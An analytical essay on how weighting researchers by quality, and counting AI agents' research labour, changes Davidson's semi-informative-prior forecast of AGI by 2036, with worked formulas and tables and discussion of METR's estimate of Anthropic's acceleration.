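An agent's value depends on how long its work takes to check as well as how often it succeeds, so a 46% success rate doesn't make it worth 46% of a researcher. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. The agents complete 46 of them, which is 138 hours of work, but someone has to check which ones succeeded. If checking takes half an hour per task, the researchers save 88 hours. If it takes an hour and a half, they lose 12. With half-hour checks, March's success rate of 23% would have saved only 19 hours, so the time saved more than quadrupled when the success rate doubled. Because agents' value can change this much as they improve, a weight for them should specify the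 date as well as the task.

The figures also cover only work that researchers chose to hand over. In OpenAI's September data, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

### Many coders and few research leaders

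Here is a hypothetical laboratory with 100 human researchers and OpenAI's ratio of agents to people. The value of an agent-day, compared with a human day on the same work, is invented, but it follows the pattern in OpenAI's data:

| Work | Human researchers | Agent-days per day | Value of one agent-day | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Running and monitoring experiments | 40 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
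| Choosing research directions | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 310 | | 181 |

The same agents count as 100 coders but only one research leader. Adding up the last column gives 181 researchers, which is correct only if people can move to the work that agents do badly. Suppose that every project needs the three kinds of work in the original proportions, and leave computing aside. The laboratory's output then depends on what happens when coders try to choose research directions:

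| When other staff choose directions | Increase in output | Researchers the agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| They do it as well as the current leaders | 2.8-fold | 181 |
| They are 1/3.7 as good at it | 2.4-fold | 145 |
| They can't do it at all | 1.1-fold | 10 |

The middle row is probably too optimistic, because it requires about 60 of the 100 people to choose directions and assumes that several mediocre choices can replace one good one. If they can't, the agents are worth much closer to 10 researchers than to 145, and the few people with excellent taste become more valuable as agents improve at everything else.

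Anthropic's figures on code show the same difficulty. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) calculated that if coding and other research work can't easily replace each other, agents might have made coding at least 23 times as fast while code output rose only eightfold. Output would have risen less than coding speed because researchers would spend the time they saved on whatever else was holding them up. Total research would then have sped up far less than coding.

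Copies of an agent also tend to have the same ideas. The ten people in the earlier example had a 40% chance of finding a better method only because their 5% chances were independent. Ten copies that always make the same choice would still have only a 5% chance between them. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp has solved this problem, but a forecaster counting today's agents can't assume this. The problem hardly matters for monitoring training runs, because that work doesn't require a variety of ideas.

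### Acceleration at Anthropic

Instead of weighting each task, one can measure how much faster a company progresses and infer the labour that would explain it. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes this possible. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

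METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies reduces the estimate to 1.4.

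METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI help alone raised progress 1.8-fold, this would take 2.9 times as much labour under Greenblatt's formula, assuming computing for experiments stayed on its earlier path. But Tadepalli argues that a company has good reason to give researchers more computing when they become more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. If computing rose in step with labour, 1.8 times as much labour would be enough. METR's central estimate is therefore consistent with agents adding 80% to 190% to the human staff's work, before allowing for its wide margin of error.

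These percentages refer to hours of work by the existing staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as meaning that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could work four hours in every hour. Hiring four times as many people would be worth less, because they would have to coordinate and the later recruits might be weaker. A forecaster who converts the 80% to 190% gain into headcount would therefore need a larger percentage increase in researchers.

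### Few insiders, with interests at stake

Staff who use agents every day know which tasks they can delegate and how much correction the results need, but the companies have asked very few of them. When Anthropic asked 16 employees how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity, the answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. By these estimates, one employee using the model counts as anywhere from 1.3 to 8 employees without it. Earlier, Anthropic had asked seven researchers whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could fully replace a junior machine-learning researcher, and all seven said no.

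Such answers are probably too high on average. METR (2026) notes that participants in its early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that finding, gave lower answers in its latest survey than any other group it looked at. METR (2026) also found that a survey Anthropic had used in a risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

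Outside experts can also underestimate AI agents. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range. So an expert's low opinion of AI agents isn't necessarily more accurate just because the expert has nothing to sell.

The companies also have conflicting interests in what they report. Impressive figures help to attract investors, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic published several of its own days after filing to go public. But Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, which gives the company a reason to report a speed-up below 2. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that the speed-up had not yet reached 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*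 (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR took no payment, so its estimate deserves more weight than the company's, although METR still depended on Anthropic for access and data.

A company could replace some of this guesswork by testing research taste directly, using its records of thousands of experiments that nobody outside has seen. It could show researchers and agents 200 pairs of past proposals and ask which one in each pair worked better, leaving out any that the participants already knew about or that appeared in the agents' training data. Random guessing would score 50%. If the best researchers scored 75%, median researchers 60% and the agents 59%, the agents would have close to median taste. The company could then reasonably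 let them choose routine experiments, but they would still be a poor substitute for the people who set its direction.

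## Calculating what quality weights do to an AGI forecast

In Davidson's researcher-year model, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 8% if every researcher counts equally. With most plausible quality weights, it is between 5% and 9%. The weights change his overall forecast, which also uses other measures of effort, by about one percentage point.

### Laplace's rule and the first-trial probability

Davidson starts from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only how often it has risen before. For AGI, Davidson counts each year since 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Before any trials, every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next trial's chance of success is 1/(n + 2), as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure before the count began. Epoch AI's *Grokking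 “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, explains these virtual trials as a way to allow for both outcomes when only one has occurred.

AI research had failed to produce AGI in 64 yearly trials by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failure in every year from 2021 through 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

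This is too high, because the rule also implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore replaces the initial 1/2 with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/N. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

where v is the number of virtual successes, which determines how slowly the forecaster loses confidence. Suppose N is 100 and there have been 100 failures. If v is 1, the chance falls from 1/100 to 1/200. If v is 10 it falls only to 1/110, and if v is 0.1 it falls all the way to 1/1,100. Davidson finds both of those reactions unreasonable and mostly uses a v of 1.

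To choose N, he looks at several kinds of past project. He lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build and succeeded in building, taking a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough that he puts the yearly chance of AGI below 1 in 130. He settles on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and calls all these arguments fairly weak.

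With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next m trials after n failures is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

The chance of success in the 16 years from 2020 is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. The same formula gives a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years of effort, which may be easier to judge than 1/300.

### Why a trial is a 1% rise in researcher-years

Calendar years ignore how many people are working. To include them, Davidson uses a standard economic model of research:

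dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. As in Ekerdt and Wu's model, φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Davidson assumes φ is below 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology's growth rate stayed roughly constant. With a φ of 1 or more, growth should have accelerated.

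Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1−φ) / (1−φ) = δ × R

where R is the cumulative number of researcher-years. A is therefore proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)). If φ is 0.5, for example, A is proportional to R², and every 1% increase in R raises A by 2.01%. If φ is −1, A is proportional to the square root of R, and every 1% increase raises A by 0.5%. Whatever the value of φ, each 1% increase in R has the same percentage effect on A as the one before.

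Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in A is equally likely to produce AGI, so each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years is equally likely to produce it too. He defines each such increase in researcher-years as a trial. He prefers percentages because he doesn't know even roughly how many zeros are in the number of researcher-years AGI requires. Under this definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 10,000 involves as many trials as going from 100,000 to a million.

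To include quality, we can replace L with quality-weighted effort. A weight that is the same for every researcher-year still changes nothing.

### Expected and actual growth

When a trial is defined as a 1% increase in researcher-years, Davidson derives the first-trial probability from the 1/300 he uses for calendar years. He reasons that 1/300 applies to a field growing at a typical rate, so the two definitions should agree for such a field. If AI has grown faster, each year has contained more trials than a year in a typical field.

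For the expected growth rate he uses 4.3% a year, the growth of effective researchers in the United States since the 1930s. At that rate, a year contains 4.2 trials, and the first-trial probability has to be about 1 in 1,270 to match the calendar-year forecast. At AI's actual growth rate, which he puts at 11%, a year contains 10.5 trials. The ratio of the two is

r = ln(1 + actual growth) / ln(1 + expected growth)

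which is 0.1044 / 0.0421, or 2.48. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half typical years, and the forecast becomes

chance by 2036, given none by 2020 = 16r / (299 + 64r + 16r)

When r is 1, this gives 4.2% again. When r is 2.48, it gives 39.7 / 497.3, or 8.0%. The formula reproduces Davidson's own results closely:

| Actual growth of AI research | r | Chance by 2036 from the formula | Davidson's figure |
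|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 7% | 1.61 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.48 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.53 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.53 | 11.0% | 11% |

The forecast changes much less than the growth rate because faster growth also means more failed trials before 2020. However large r is, the chance can't exceed 16/80, or 20%.

### Changing the weights

Each earlier idea about average quality implies a growth rate for quality-weighted effort, which we can put into the formula. For the table, we assume that headcount grows by 11% a year and that average quality follows the same trend until 2036 as it has since 1956.

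| Assumption about AI researchers | Growth of weighted effort | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality stays constant | 11% | 8.0% |
| The pool of talent grows by 15% a year (a = 2) | 13% | 8.7% |
| Average ability falls by 1.2% a year, as in American research | 9.7% | 7.4% |
| The best join first, and ability varies as much as among physicists | 6–8% | 5.6–6.7% |
| Average quality falls ninefold in 64 years | 7.3% | 6.2% |
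| Effort grows only as √N, as in Price's elite | 5.4% | 5.0% |

Even the last assumption, which the evidence hardly supports, lowers the forecast by only three points. It halves the remaining trials, from the equivalent of 40 typical years to 20. But it also halves the past failures, from 159 to 79, which makes AGI look less difficult.

A forecaster could go further and count only a fixed number of researchers, such as the best 100 in each year. The short formula would then give zero, which is wrong because cumulative effort rises even when yearly effort is constant. If the group had accumulated 24 years' worth of work by 1956, as steady growth of 4.3% a year before then would imply, its cumulative effort would rise by 18% between 2020 and 2036, and the chance of AGI would be 1.2%. Counting only this group assumes that the ten-thousandth researcher adds nothing, which none of the studies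 of ordinary scientists supports.

A recent change in average researcher quality can affect the forecast as much as a slow change over decades. If quality had been constant until 2020 and then permanently halved, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.6%, compared with 10.5% if it had doubled. Forecasters should therefore care more about who has recently joined AI companies than about how much better early researchers like John McCarthy were than today's.

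### Extra weight for the founders

Suppose every researcher-year from 1956 to 1976 gets a weight of 10 and every later one a weight of 1. If research effort grows steadily at 11% a year, those first 20 years account for just under 1% of unweighted cumulative effort by 2020. The weighting raises their share to about 8%.

The effect on the forecast depends on how much research we assume came before 1956. There must have been some, or the first hour of research at Dartmouth would have increased the total by an infinite percentage. Davidson assumes, in a footnote, that AI technology was already growing steadily by 1956. At 11% growth, this implies a starting stock equal to nearly ten years of research at the 1956 level, or about 96 researcher-years if the field had ten people.

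Giving the founders more weight can raise or lower the forecast, depending on how the starting stock is weighted. If the stock keeps a weight of 1, the founders' extra work mostly counts as additional failure, and the chance by 2036 falls slightly to 7.7%. If the stock also gets a weight of 10, cumulative effort rises only 87-fold between 1956 and 2020 instead of 796-fold, so there have been fewer failed trials and the chance rises to 8.6%.

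The starting stock is also uncertain. If it was 10 researcher-years instead of 96, the chance is 7.2% with no quality weights at all. The *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by criticizing mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions instead of stating them at the start. That criticism seems fair here, since an assumption in a footnote changes the forecast about as much as a tenfold weight on two decades of research.

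### Comparing AI with other fields

Davidson's 4.3% comes from research spending and the 11% from counts of papers, so they measure different things. If AI's growth were also measured by spending, it would probably be higher in recent years, because companies have spent so much on computing.

We can instead use headcounts on both sides. Ekerdt and Wu's figures imply that the number of American researchers has grown by 2.6% to 3.2% a year since 1960. Using these as the expected rate gives a 9.4% to 10.4% chance of AGI by 2036. But national totals mostly reflect large, slow-growing fields. A few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could produce the same overall growth, and AI began as a small field. Davidson therefore also tries 8.6%, the upper end of the growth rates that Bloom and colleagues found for individual fields, which lowers the chance to 5.1%. The choice of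 comparison thus affects the forecast more than most of the quality weights do.

A forecaster who adjusts AI for quality should also adjust the fields it is compared with. If effort grows as √N in every field, the logarithmic growth rates of AI and of a typical field both halve, so r stays at 2.48 and the chance returns to 8.0%. Davidson makes the same argument about researchers who duplicate one another's work. The correction cancels out if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress in every field.

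A quality correction can change the forecast even when it is the same for every field. Suppose average ability falls by 1.2% a year in AI and in other fields. The typical field loses more than a quarter of its growth, while AI loses about a ninth, so in this model r rises to 3.07 and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises slightly, to 9.0%. The true increase would be smaller, because the calculation treats 4.3% as headcount growth, when it is the growth of effective researchers, which already allows for some loss of talent.

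Nobody seems to have measured quality-weighted growth in AI and in comparable fields with the same method. One could count the authors who published in selective journals and conferences in 1990 and in 2020, using the same rule for 20 fields, including AI. If the number of such authors had grown 2.5 times as fast in AI as in the median field, on a logarithmic scale, Davidson's r would be about right.

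### The effect on the overall forecast

Davidson's central estimate puts only 30% of its initial weight on researcher-years. It puts another 30% on calendar years, 30% on rules based on the computing power used to train the largest AI systems, and 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible.

He then adjusts these weights according to how well each rule predicted that there would be no AGI by 2020. The researcher-year rule had given AGI a 35% chance of arriving by then, compared with 18% for the calendar-year rule, so the researcher-year rule's weight falls from 30% to about 26%.

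Applying the same kind of formula to all his rules gives a total of 7.4%, close to the 7.5% that Davidson rounds to 8%. We can then change only the researcher-year rule:

| Researcher-year rule | Its chance by 2036 | Overall chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant average quality | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Effort grows as √N in AI only | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Headcount growth of 2.6% in typical fields | 10.4% | 7.9% |
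| Only a fixed number of researchers count | 1.2% | 5.2% |

The first-trial probability matters far more than the quality weights. With 11% growth, the researcher-year rule gives 3.3% if the first-trial probability for a calendar year is 1/1,000 and 13% if it is 1/100. Replacing headcount with √N lowers these figures to 1.8% and 10%. Other choices can matter about as much as the weights. Davidson reports that using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the rule's central estimate from about 8% to 6%, while starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises it to 10%. He presents results to two significant figures but doesn't think the second is meaningful, so a quality weight that moves the total from 7.4% to 6.5% makes barely any meaningful difference.

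### Definitions of a trial that make weights matter more

Quality weights have little effect partly because a trial is defined as a percentage increase. Davidson considered two other definitions of a trial, and the weights have a very large effect under one of them.

The simplest definition counts every researcher-year as one trial. The 10,000th researcher-year is then as likely to produce AGI as the tenth, and the yearly number of trials grows as fast as the field. Another definition counts percentage increases in the number of researchers within each calendar year. The number of trials in a year then depends on the logarithm of the number of people working that year, so each additional person adds less in a larger field, but work done in earlier years doesn't affect the count.

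To compare all three, suppose that a typical field starts with ten researchers, grows by 4.3% a year and has a 25% chance of success in its first century. AI also starts with ten but grows by 11%. The chances of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, are then:

| A trial is | Headcount | Everyone in AI gets a weight of 9 | Weighted effort starts at 10 and grows as √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |
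| A 1% rise in researchers within a year | 8.6% | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| One researcher-year | 73% | 80% | 12% |

If each researcher-year counts as one trial, the forecast falls from 73% to 12% when effort grows as √N. Even a constant weight changes the forecast, because nine times as many researcher-years means nine times as many trials.

Davidson rejects this definition for good reasons. It would follow from his economic model only if φ were exactly 1, for which there is no evidence, or if each absolute improvement in technology were equally likely to produce AGI. It also concentrates the probability of AGI in the short period when the growing field reaches roughly the required number of researcher-years. And if exponentially growing effort had failed for 1,000 years, a forecaster using this definition would still be as confident as ever that AGI would arrive in the next year. Davidson finds the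 results of the within-year definition plausible but sees no simple connection between that definition and his economic model.

Quality weights would matter much more to someone with good reason to think that AGI needs a particular amount of work, say a million researcher-years. If the true quality-weighted total so far were 100,000 years instead of 500,000, 90% of the work would remain instead of half.

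### The forecast from the end of 2026

If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure and there will be ten years left until the end of 2036. The researcher-year rule then gives

10r / (299 + 70r + 10r)

which is 5.0% with 11% growth and 3.1% if effort grows as √N. Using the 8.8% growth in AI publications from 2013 to 2024 instead of 11% gives 4.4%. Most of the fall from 8.0% comes from the shorter period. Over the 16 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2042, the chance would still be 7.7%.

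These figures assume that people do all the research. Davidson points out that the number of human researchers can't grow indefinitely. If the roughly 22,000 AI researchers of 2019 increased by 12.9% a year until 2100, there would be 360 million of them, or about 5% of today's world population. He expects the number to level off before then, but notes that this leaves out any increase in effective researchers from using AI systems.

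We can include AI labour by adding it to cumulative effort:

| AI's contribution from 2027 to 2036 | Cumulative effort in 2036 compared with 2026 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8-fold | 5.0% |
| Doubles the output of every researcher | 4.7-fold | 7.2% |
| Raises cumulative effort to ten times its 2026 level | 10-fold | 10.4% |
| Makes cumulative effort ten times what people alone would reach | 28-fold | 14.4% |

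A tenfold rise in cumulative effort is equivalent to about 55 typical years of research, whenever it happens. To reach it by 2036, AI agents would have to do, on average, about seven times as much research each year as the whole human field did in 2026. This is a much larger contribution than METR's estimates for Anthropic imply so far, but agents are easy to copy and are improving quickly.

Because the quality of AI labour matters as well as the amount, a sevenfold increase in agent-hours might produce much less than a sevenfold increase in research, as in the hypothetical laboratory of coders and research leaders. The weight a forecaster gives to AI labour can therefore change the result by more than any plausible weight on human researchers.

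### Objections to the framework

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the idea of a "first trial" useless, arguing that it makes no sense to treat it as a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. Davidson answers a related objection, that research is continuous, by making the trials much smaller. Each trial in his calculations is a 0.01% increase, with a lower first-trial probability to match, and making the trials even smaller doesn't change the results. The first-trial probability is therefore only a convenient way to express a belief about a longer period, such as a 25% chance of success in the first century. But someone still has to choose the 25%, and Davidson's list of past technologies includes only those that succeeded, though he says he tried to correct for this.

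Assuming that every trial has the same chance of success is also unrealistic. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many steps had to come first. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He kept the overall chance of success in the first 100 years unchanged, so these models gave lower chances in the early years and higher ones later. With calendar-year trials, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and to 6.9% for 100.

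The results stay close because these models don't assume anything about how many achievements remain. For all the isolated forecaster knows, there is only one left. Even a little knowledge about AI itself, such as that several independent achievements remain, could make the chance far lower. In Davidson's example, which uses Laplace's original rule, the chance by 2036 falls from 20% with one remaining achievement to 0.8% with three. That example treats the achievements as completely independent, which is unlikely.

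A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggests that such reasoning would also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that extend life faster than people age. Davidson partly anticipated this, arguing that a first-trial probability above 1/100 would predict too many revolutionary technologies, and that projects without a serious research field behind them should get a much lower one. This safeguard is reasonable, but it shows how much the forecast depends on which projects someone considers similar to AGI.

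Another comment on the *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* argues from growth in the number of people interested in when AI will arrive. If that number grows exponentially until AGI, about half of these people will live within one doubling time of AGI, so a randomly chosen one should expect it soon. At 11% annual growth, the number doubles in under seven years. But researchers in 1980 could have made the same argument, and they would have been wrong. Davidson's model takes those decades of failure into account. As he acknowledges, though, it doesn't treat the growth itself as evidence, even though people may be joining AI because it is making impressive progress.

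Davidson deliberately left out that progress, which is the most important omission. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 reduced his overall probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

By the end of 2026, the omission probably makes the figures too low. The researcher-year rule gives the same 5.0% it would have given if AI had made no progress since 2020, even though AI has begun to do a good share of the research at leading companies. Anyone using the 5.0% as a current forecast should adjust it for what AI can now do.

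Suppose a forecaster thinks the progress seen so far is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. The 5.0% then becomes 34%, and the 3.1% from the √N elite becomes 24%. If the forecaster thinks it is 30 times as likely, the 5.0% becomes 61%. Disagreement about how to interpret recent progress then changes the forecast much more than disagreement about how to weight researchers.
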